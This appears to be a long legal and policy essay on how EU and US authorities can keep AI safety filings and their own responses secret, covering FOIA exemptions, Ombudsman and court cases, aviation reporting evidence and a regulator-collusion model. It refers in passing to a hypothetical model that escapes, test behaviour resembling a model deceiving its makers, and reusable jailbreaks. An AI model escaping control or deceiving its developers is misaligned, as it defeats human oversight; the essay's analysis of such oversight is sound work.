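The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess each year the risks they pose to society. The platforms send their reports to the Commission and later publish them with redactions. On September 26, 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for the first report from X, formerly Twitter, which it had received 12 days earlier. The Commission refused, at first citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, and it later argued that the report was part of the investigation file and therefore covered by a general presumption against disclosure.

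The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff read the report. In November 2025, the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* found that the Commission should have examined the report individually. Courts had allowed presumptions of confidentiality under laws that close files to the public, but the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports, even during an investigation. The Ombudsman concluded that not everything in the reports could be commercially sensitive.

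The Commission still refused, saying that it could not judge which parts of the report were commercially sensitive and that the journalist's wish to check whether X was obeying the law was a private interest. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), issued on May 7, rejected both arguments and confirmed a finding of maladministration. Judging what is commercially sensitive is part of the Commission's job under Regulation 1049/2001, and the risks of large platforms are a matter of public interest. But the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding. More than two and a half years after asking, the journalist had only the redacted version that X had published.

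The Commission used X's report to open an investigation, and outsiders learned this from the Commission's announcement. The journalist's request would have met the same kind of refusal if the Commission had ignored the report, since the Commission says it needs confidentiality from the moment a report arrives, while it decides whether to investigate. According to the journalist, the Commission had also used the presumption to refuse two similar requests where it had not opened a formal investigation.

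The Commission would have a stronger case for a presumption covering AI incident reports. The Ombudsman's main argument was that platforms must publish their risk reports, but neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a developer to publish an incident report. Article 78 also gives the Commission a duty of confidentiality much like those courts have relied on elsewhere. A requester could reply that an agency cannot presume harm to an investigation it never started, but would still have to address the developer's commercial interests. The Commission's list of presumptions may not survive anyway, because by November 2025 two challenges to its new access rules were before the General Court.

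Someone looking for a buried report might do better to ask for the Commission's own records. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner ByteDance, requested internal communications about how the Commission had decided to regulate TikTok. The Commission refused but told him it had found 15 documents: three sets of minutes, 11 notes and a presentation. In *Batchelor v Commission* (2026), the EU General Court accepted this as enough explanation, even without a list of the individual documents.

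That is still more than a California agency has to tell a requester. If the Commission refused a request about the escaped model but said it had found one incident report and nothing else, even the refusal would be a clue. However, the requester would first have to suspect that a model had escaped.

### Who may see the file

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets the procedure for fining developers of general-purpose models. It gives only the developer under investigation a right to see the file. The developer must wait until the Commission sends it preliminary findings, and then gets redacted copies of the documents those findings mention.

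The developer can also name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read nearly the whole file without redactions. They must promise not to pass on what they read, even to the developer, and can use it only in that case or in related proceedings under the act. They have no right to see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence, so they could not use this access to find out whether an official had ignored an earlier warning.

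Journalists, researchers and people harmed by a model have no right to see the file under this regulation. A company that builds products on the developer's model can complain to the AI Office. If its complaint led to proceedings, the company may comment before the Commission closes them, but the regulation doesn't give it a right to see the file either.

The procedure does let the Commission publish more, for example to tell the public about a dangerous model. It can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also release confidential information when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week to object.

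But the Commission can use them only once it has opened proceedings, and it has no duty to open any. If it opens proceedings and then drops them, it must adopt a formal closing decision. If it ignores a report from the start, there are no preliminary findings, no right to see the file and no closing decision for anyone to request. A long enough delay can also rule out a fine, because the Commission generally loses its power to fine a developer five years after the misconduct ends. Any step it takes to investigate, such as requesting documents, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

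The rules are somewhat better for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The AI Office supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model. A national regulator that suspects such a system violates the law can ask the AI Office to look into it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers or explain why not, so at least one outsider can force it to account for doing nothing. No such deadline applies to reports about models under Article 55, although a national regulator that received a copy could still ask questions.

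The AI Office must also publish its decision when it makes a company's promises binding, closes a case without finding a violation, or finds that one of these systems does not comply with the law. The public should therefore hear about cases the office drops as well as those it pursues. But if it never opens a case, it has no such decision to publish.

### What the European Parliament can demand

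In January 2026 the US House Judiciary Committee, not the European Parliament, released the Commission's confidential, unpublished decision fining the technology company X €120 million, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

The AI Act doesn't give members of the European Parliament any right to read incident reports or model reports. They can ask the Commission questions, which the EU's treaties require it to answer. A member could ask how many serious-incident reports the AI Office had received, and how many of them it had contacted the developer about. The Commission would struggle to argue that those numbers were trade secrets. But it could still give a vague answer, and members have no quick way to force a better one.

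Parliament can also ask for the documents themselves. A 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission set out how the Commission would share confidential information, with precautions such as secure reading rooms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Commission let members read a vaccine contract in such a room, but only after redacting it. Several members requested fuller versions of the vaccine contracts under Regulation 1049/2001, as any citizen can, and then sued.

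In July 2024 the General Court ruled partly in the applicants' favor. Among other things, it found that they had good reason to ask for the names of the officials who negotiated the contracts, because without the names nobody could check for conflicts of interest. The Commission appealed. The court's reasoning could also help someone who suspected collusion between AI Office staff and a developer.

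Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry into suspected maladministration or breaches of EU law if a quarter of its members request it. Suppressing a report could well count as either. The Commission must give the committee the documents it needs, unless rules on secrecy or security prevent it. The committee can't punish witnesses who refuse to appear, and it can't examine facts already before a court. Parliament has sought stronger powers since 2012, but it needs the consent of the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments.

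Parliament's strongest power is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote. It has never done so. In 1999, after a panel of experts reported mismanagement and favoritism, the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned under threat of such a vote. Some of the evidence had come from Paul van Buitenen, an auditor whom the Commission suspended after he gave internal documents to members of Parliament.

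## What can the US federal government keep secret about its dealings with AI developers?

Congress has not passed a law like SB 53, so developers mostly choose what to tell federal agencies about the dangers of their models. The federal public-records law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), has no exemption specifically for AI safety filings, but three of its nine exemptions could cover most of what a developer sends: those for confidential business information, information that another statute makes secret, and classified information.

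FOIA gives requesters one advantage over California's records law. If a requester sues, the agency usually has to describe each document it is withholding and explain why, in a list called a *Vaughn index* after a 1973 case. As in California, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case had sent its warning to a federal agency instead of Cal OES. If someone sued under FOIA for every record about it, and the index listed the warning but no reply, memo or meeting, the agency had probably done nothing. However, FOIA doesn't apply to the President's closest advisers, so a requester couldn't obtain records that only they held.

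### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtains from someone outside government and that is "privileged or confidential." The leading case on safety reports is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a nonprofit run by the nuclear power industry had compiled reports on plant safety from employees' candid comments. Cowen's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* explains that the nonprofit voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission would not release them without the nonprofit's consent. A public-interest group asked for the reports, and the commission refused.

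The case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which decides many FOIA disputes. Since 1974 that court had let agencies withhold business information only if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* the court kept this test for information that companies must submit, but ruled that information they volunteer is exempt if they would not customarily release it to the public. The Justice Department called this "categorical" protection. The commission could keep the safety reports secret without showing that their release would hurt anyone.

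The group had warned the court that agencies and companies might conspire to hide information by agreeing that a company would volunteer what the agency could have demanded. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. An agency that preferred a quiet arrangement with an AI developer to a formal demand could rely on the same reasoning.

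The Supreme Court removed the competitive-harm test in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. After a trial, a judge found that any harm to the stores would not be substantial and ordered the department to release the figures. Gorsuch (2019), in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, wrote for the majority that FOIA never mentions substantial harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

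The ruling made it easier for the government to withhold reports that companies must file, but voluntary reports still have some advantages. The court did not decide whether information loses its protection if a company hands it over without a promise of secrecy. A developer that volunteers a report can insist on such a promise first, while one that is legally required to file is less able to demand one.

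Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to release exempt information unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or another law prohibits release. When filing is voluntary, an agency can argue that publishing the reports would make developers stop sharing them. That argument is weaker when filing is mandatory, although developers might put less in their reports.

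A requester could also argue that a warning about a model isn't commercial information. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the appeals court in Washington ruled that information does not become commercial just because its release would have commercial consequences. A developer would therefore need more than the argument that news of a dangerous model would drive away customers. But the court had accepted in *Critical Mass* that safety reports on nuclear plants were commercial, and a safety report on a company's main product seems similar.

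Exemption 4 has no equivalent of the EU's public-interest override, so if a filing meets the test, a judge could not order its release just because the warning was alarming. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, so an official who wanted to publish the warning would need a law that allowed it.

### Secrecy that another statute requires

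Exemption 3 covers information that another statute exempts from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding the information or specify what to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number. A president cannot create such an exemption by executive order.

Several existing statutes could apply to AI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires agencies to withhold the "cyber threat indicators" that companies share under it, which include descriptions of software vulnerabilities. If a developer reported that its model had escaped by exploiting a flaw in a common program, the law could cover the description of the flaw. The law would be harder to apply to the date of the report or to the agency's decision to ignore it.

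The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, has a much broader statute. Under this 1959 law, nothing requires the NSA to disclose any information about its activities. If the developer sent its warning to the NSA, those activities would include the agency's response or its decision not to respond.

Congress can also make compelled reports very secret. The one broad federal reporting requirement for frontier developers is an example. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and their safety test results.

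Under the Defense Production Act, a company can ask the government to keep the information it reports confidential. Officials then may not publish it unless the President finds that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense, and an official who willfully violates this restriction can be imprisoned for up to a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty to report but did not make any earlier reports public.

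### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification requires officials to be able to identify the damage that disclosure could cause. It forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. A judge can read a document in private to check whether it was properly classified, but judges usually give great weight to officials' views about national security.

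Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A developer's account of its model may therefore be harder to classify than an agency's analysis of the same model. If the NSA tested the model in the hypothetical case and confirmed that it could escape, officials could classify the test results even if the original warning was unclassified.

Exemptions 1 and 3 often protect the same information. In *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI*, a 2025 case about US intelligence agencies, the judge noted that the two exemptions require different analyses, according to the Justice Department's summary. But in this case both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. An agency that cites both exemptions can withhold the information if either one applies.

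### "Neither confirm nor deny"

An agency can refuse even to say whether a record exists if the answer would reveal exempt information. Lawyers call this a *Glomar response*, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency could give this answer, but said the agency must publicly justify it in as much detail as it can.

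The same court applied the rule to a technology company's dealings with the NSA in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. NSA* (2012). Google had announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had attacked it, and newspapers reported that it was seeking the NSA's help. A privacy group requested communications between Google and the NSA. The NSA cited its 1959 statute and refused to say whether any existed.

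The court upheld the refusal, even for unsolicited messages that Google might have sent. It reasoned that confirming their existence could reveal whether the NSA had investigated the threat, considered it serious, or acted on it. Someone would need those facts to show that an agency had ignored a report.

A Glomar response to a request about the hypothetical warning would keep the warning closer to a deep secret. The agency would not provide an index, and the requester could not tell whether the agency had ignored the warning, acted on it or never received one. The main way to defeat a Glomar response is to show that the government has already officially acknowledged that the records exist. News reports or leaks generally aren't enough.

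Agencies outside the intelligence community can do something similar. The Food and Drug Administration generally will not confirm that a company has applied to sell a new drug unless the application is already public. An AI developer could argue that the existence of an unreleased model deserves the same protection.

### Testing agreements and the order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the government. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). CAISI already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. These arrangements are voluntary, so what the companies tell CAISI gets the stronger form of protection under Exemption 4. But the government produces CAISI's test results itself,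 so to withhold them it would have to show that they would reveal a company's confidential information, or use another exemption.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, White House officials told it to pause public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Outsiders would be less likely to hear about any alarming findings, or to be able to ask what officials had done about them.

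On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic an order that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, the company had 90 minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. Before lifting all the controls on June 30, the bureau let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without publishing their names or how it had chosen them.

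A 2018 export-control law requires the Commerce Department to withhold license applications and related information, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. FOIA Exemption 3 could therefore cover some of what Anthropic told the bureau. The public learned that something had happened because customers lost access to the models. Customers would not have noticed if the bureau had looked at the same evidence and decided to do nothing.

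### The secret review framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, led to the pause in CAISI's reports. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks or other advanced computer operations. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help choose those partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

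Each part of this process makes secrecy easier. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, so the agency's 1959 statute could apply. The tests are classified. Developers can share their models under "nondisclosure requirements." These cannot create a FOIA exemption, but they could provide the promise of secrecy that helps an agency use Exemption 4. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide, describes these protections as critical for developers that want to protect their models from public-records requests and spies.

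The order doesn't say that the framework itself is classified. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete but would not describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official telling reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4.

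In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the website Lawfare, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework on August 7. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) raised the possibility of favoritism, citing a report that Trump took a close interest in companies' donations to his political causes. It didn't present evidence that a donation had affected a decision about AI.

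Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1. Two weeks later the government had produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly." The group then narrowed its request. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

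In a letter dated October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 remaining records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index:

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
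| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations, legal advice and some communications with the President. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for Exemption 3.

The government may struggle to justify withholding the whole framework. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, if they follow a special procedure, but a judge may ask why they described this one in August as if it were unclassified. It also isn't obvious that all seven pages consist of cyber threat indicators. Exemption 5 generally protects the discussion that leads to a policy rather than the finished policy, although the privilege for presidential communications can extend further. In 2013 a federal judge rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive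 on foreign aid and ordered its release, partly because officials had circulated it widely.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers gave it, and Gorsuch cited customer lists as an example of what Congress meant Exemption 4 to protect. A requester could reply that the decision about who gets access is the government's own, even if a company supplied the names.

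None of these records appears to be a safety filing, so the refusal isn't evidence that the government suppressed one. But without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it requires anyone to respond when a developer or tester finds that a model is dangerous. The index revealed that officials had sent 28 messages about trusted partners between June 25 and September 17, which a Glomar response would have hidden.

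### What Congress could change

Congress could make safety filings compulsory and decide how secret they should be. The draft Great American AI Act would write the states' approach into federal law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap that Trump's order left, and argues that officials could publish the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified.

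To copy the states' blanket exemptions, Congress would have to cite Exemption 3 in the law, so anyone reading the bill could see that it made the filings secret. If a law required filings but didn't cite Exemption 3, most of them would depend on Exemption 4 for secrecy, and agencies would have to defend each refusal under the *Argus Leader* test.

The choice would matter even more under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers would have good reason to want a strict secrecy clause for that material. If the clause also covered the department's test results and its correspondence with developers, it could hide a failure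 to act on them.

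## Why keep AI safety reports confidential at all?

Although officials can use secrecy to hide their own inaction, governments also have legitimate reasons to keep safety filings confidential. Attackers and competitors could learn from a published filing. Companies might report less, or write more guardedly, if they expected the public to read their reports. Early reports may also be wrong and frighten people needlessly. These reasons support withholding much of what a developer writes, but they rarely justify withholding the date a filing arrived or what the agency did about it.

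### Helping attackers

Suppose a developer reports that a certain series of questions makes its model explain how to build a biological weapon. Anyone who read the report before the developer fixed the problem could ask the same questions.

A safety report that describes a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, might help attackers even after the developer fixes its own model. Bommasani and colleagues point out in the California Report that people can reuse jailbreaks on other companies' models, which would remain vulnerable until their developers fixed the problem too. A filing about stolen model weights could likewise show another thief how to get in. The California Legislature had dangers like these in mind when it exempted safety filings from public-records law.

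But the California Report supports less secrecy than the Legislature adopted. Bommasani and colleagues think officials can safely publish general information about a risk, especially if other models have already shown it. They would keep a specific flaw private until the people who can fix it have had advance notice. They also doubt that hiding weaknesses will keep AI systems safe for long. These views support delaying disclosure, but California's exemption never expires.

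Just knowing that a report exists could sometimes help an attacker. Hackers who learned that a developer had filed an incident report two days after releasing a model would know that the model probably had a weakness worth looking for. A foreign intelligence service that heard about a warning about an unreleased model would know which company to spy on. These dangers fade once the developer fixes the weakness, or releases or retires the model.

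### Exposing valuable research

An internal-use summary might mention that a company has trained a model to run its own experiments. Even if the summary left out the method, competitors would learn that the idea works and is worth spending money on.

Developers stand to gain from this argument, and legislators have largely accepted it. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both let companies leave commercial secrets out of what they publish.

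Bommasani and colleagues accept the argument only in part. They argue that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can share the rest with the government at little risk, as long as the government keeps it secure. They also think developers currently publish so little that they could publish much more without giving up anything valuable. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about measures to reduce risk was 31%.

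Trade secrecy also has little to do with an agency's own conduct. It may protect a developer's training method, but it doesn't cover the fact that an official never replied to the developer's letter.

### Discouraging companies from reporting

Most of the evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountainside in Virginia, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had reported an earlier close call to their company, which warned its own pilots. But United had no way to share the warning with pilots at other airlines (General Aviation News, 2012).

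In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program, which attracted few reports or none, depending on the account. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), pilots stayed away because the FAA could punish them for what they admitted. Many in aviation also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions.

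NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over the program in 1976. It removed names from the reports, and the FAA agreed to waive punishment for most violations if someone reported the incident promptly. NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, though the program's designers had expected 2,000.

People clearly reported more when they felt safe, but how much of the increase came from confidentiality is uncertain, because NASA's involvement, the removal of names and the waiver were all introduced together. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed keeping the anonymity but dropping the waiver, which he said had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years. Pilots and air traffic controllers objected that the system would not survive without the waiver, and the FAA narrowed it instead.

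NASA disclosed the dangers in safety bulletins and studies based on the reports, and the public could generally get copies. The system's success is therefore good evidence for hiding who made a report, but not for hiding what went wrong.

Denmark provides more direct evidence of the effect of publicity. In 1997 its freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports it had received. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007), a presentation by Henning Christensen, one of the authority's directors. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed, but publicity is the most likely explanation for such a large and sudden fall.

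A 2001 Danish law made reporting compulsory, banned officials from disclosing the reports, and protected people from prosecution based on what they had reported. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says that flight reports then rose by more than 75%. Here too, several changes came at once, so confidentiality may not explain the whole rise.

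The Danish authority still published a yearly summary without names, and from 2004 the summary covered the authority's reactions to the reports. By March 2007 the authority had received about 3,700 reports a year on average, slightly more than the 3,617 it received in 2002. Pilots apparently kept reporting even though anyone could read how officials had responded.

Fear of punishment may discourage reporting more than fear of publicity does. Dutch prosecutors pursued three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's airport. Citing Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, Moxon wrote that the case led to a 50% drop in reports.

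Confidential reports are also typically more candid than others, according to Dekker and Laursen (2007) in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* found that confidential reports contained more information about latent failures, the underlying problems that make a pilot's mistake more likely. But people with a lot to say about their employer's failings may be more likely to choose a confidential channel.

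### When reporting is a legal duty

SB 53 requires developers to report, whereas American pilots can choose whether to tell NASA about a mistake. California therefore has less reason to worry about losing reports, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee that they arrive. Croatian hospitals must by law report certain serious events, but according to *Culture of Blame*, only 49 of 63 filed full reports in 2014, listing 17 events between them. The California Report mentions similar evidence of poor compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for the companies that face it, at no more than 0.2% of their yearly revenue, so they might well fear bad publicity more than the fine.

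Fines are even less useful for making a company candid, because the developer decides how hard to investigate a strange test result, whether the result counts as an incident, and how much to write about it. If the state published every filing, the company that searched hardest for problems could appear to have the most dangerous models, and its competitors would learn to search less thoroughly.

However, SB 53 may reassure developers less than the aviation systems reassured pilots, so confidentiality may produce less candor than the aviation figures suggest. The law keeps filings from the public, but it doesn't promise that the state won't penalize a company for what it admits, and someone suing the company might still obtain the filing. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably tone the filing down.

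### Causing needless alarm

New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. By then a developer may still not know what happened, and behavior that looked like a model deceiving its makers could turn out to be a bug in the testing software. If the state immediately published the first report, many people would see the alarming headline and miss the correction. Companies would also have a reason to report late.

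The California Legislature did not mention false alarms when it justified the state's exemption. Bommasani and colleagues raise the related problem that serious events can get lost among trivial ones if a law requires reports of too many kinds of events.

The FAA's count of near collisions shows how such figures can mislead. The agency counted one whenever a pilot believed it had happened, however far apart the aircraft were. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, says specialists did not consider the totals a particularly good measure of danger. Reports of near collisions rose in 1985, yet that year had the second-lowest number of midair collisions in two decades.

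But the FAA had also used an incomplete count of near collisions to reassure people. In 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then cited a falling number of near collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group used FOIA to get the original reports and found that the agency had left many of them out of its count. The FAA later raised its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589. It also began to log every report on arrival and to require an investigation within 90 days.

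The group caught the mistake by comparing the reports the FAA had received with the ones it had counted, which did not require knowing exactly what had happened in each cockpit. The risk of false alarms is a good reason to wait for an investigation before publishing a developer's account, but it would not have justified hiding how many reports the FAA had left out of its count.

### What publicity can achieve

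Keeping safety information confidential has a drawback, because publicity can push companies to behave more safely. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. Starting in 2009, or earlier in two regions, OSHA's regional offices generally issued a press release when an employer's penalties passed $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

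A workplace with penalties just above the cutoff should be much like one just below it, except that it is more likely to get a press release. Johnson used this to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby. OSHA didn't always follow its rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points, and the estimate adjusts for that.

Over the next three years, inspectors found 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3, at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, describes this as a 73% drop and says one press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections. The exact size is uncertain, because Johnson's margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.4 violations to the disappearance of nearly all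 of them. Johnson found no measurable effect in areas where few workplaces had unions, which suggests employers were mainly worried about how their workers would react.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines a 2010 law that made companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. The government had published the same records online since 2000, so the law only made them easier to notice.

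The study compared changes at about 2,700 mines owned by these companies with changes at about 23,500 other mines. In a 2016 draft, Christensen and colleagues estimated that the new rule reduced safety citations by 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by about 0.9%. Citations may have fallen partly because inspectors became more lenient once a citation had bigger consequences. That would not explain the fall in injuries, although mines report their own injuries and could have reported fewer of them.

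Both studies examined violations found by government inspectors. Neither tested what happens when a government publishes a company's own warning about itself, and Denmark's experience suggests that companies might stop submitting such warnings. Publishing an agency's response to an AI safety filing would be more like issuing an OSHA press release, because it would reveal an official action rather than a company's warning. But the studies measured how companies reacted to publicity, so they can't show whether officials would become more diligent if the public could see their work.

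### Hiding the contents and hiding the response

The case for secrecy depends on which piece of information the government wants to withhold:

| Reason for secrecy | Technical details | The existence of an incident report | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping attackers | Strong until developers fix the flaw | Sometimes strong, but not for long | Weak, unless the response reveals the flaw |
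| Exposing research | Strong while competitors don't know the details | Weak, unless it reveals a secret model | Weak |
| Discouraging reports | Fairly strong | Fairly strong if the public learns the company's name | Weak |
| Causing alarm | Strong until someone has checked the facts | Strong at first | Weak once the agency has finished its work |

Hiding the existence of an internal-use summary is harder to justify than hiding the existence of an incident report. Large developers have to send summaries on a regular schedule, so disclosing that one had arrived would not embarrass anybody or help a hacker. Disclosing that an incident report was filed reveals that something went wrong. Because there are only a few large frontier developers, people might guess which company filed it even if the state withheld the name.

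An agency's response can also reveal what was in a filing. If Cal OES asked data centers to look for a stolen model, publishing the request could warn the thief. The agency could reasonably keep the request secret until the search was over. It would have to account publicly for every filing, after a delay long enough to protect work in progress. If it published only the cases in which it had done nothing, people could infer that it was acting on the rest.

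In the hypothetical case, Cal OES could reveal when it received the developer's summary and that it asked no questions, without mentioning that the model might escape. Those facts alone would prove little, since many summaries may need no reply. An outsider would have to read the summary to tell an ignored warning from routine paperwork.

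## Why might a regulator bury a report, and how does secrecy help?

An official might bury an alarming report to gain some benefit if the risk of being caught seems small enough. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem, in which an inspector finds something a firm wants hidden and the firm can offer a favor in return for silence. Their models show what would persuade an official to speak up, and why that is harder when reports are confidential.

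### The inspector who can gain by keeping quiet

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes an organization with three levels. A *principal* at the top wants to know what a worker or firm at the bottom is doing but can't watch it directly, so the principal hires a *supervisor*. In one of his examples, a government relies on its defense department to oversee a contractor. For an AI safety filing in California, the state legislature could be the principal, Cal OES the supervisor, and a frontier developer the firm.

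In another of Tirole's examples, an engineer checks a sample of the pieces a worker has made and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer earns the same salary whatever the report says, the engineer has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer can report fewer faults and the two can share what the worker gains. If the principal has no other way to judge the work, the reports become worthless and there is no point in hiring an engineer.

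In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) applied this idea to a regulated monopoly. The firm makes extra profit if its costs are low and Congress doesn't know. A regulator sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, and can either show it to Congress or claim to have found nothing. The regulator can't invent evidence.

An AI safety filing differs in that the firm itself supplies the evidence. A developer can have reason to write a warning and still hope that nobody acts on it. SB 53 requires the summary and bans misleading statements, so filing an honest one avoids a penalty. If the agency then does nothing, the developer can keep using the model. If the model later causes harm, the developer can point out that it told the state.

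### The price of silence

Suppose the agency's silence is worth 20 to the developer, in units of money or anything else people value. The developer would give up at most 20 to get it. The official would gain less than that, because some of a favor's value is lost in delivering it. A bribe could lead to prosecution, for example, and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than its price.

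Laffont and Tirole write the firm's cost of giving the regulator one unit of benefit as 1 + λ, where λ (lambda) is the waste. If λ is 1, each unit of benefit costs the developer 2, and its best offer is worth 10 to the official. To prevent collusion, the legislature must make revealing the warning worth at least 10 more to the official than hiding it. The general rule is:

**reward for revealing ≥ firm's gain from silence ÷ (1 + λ)**

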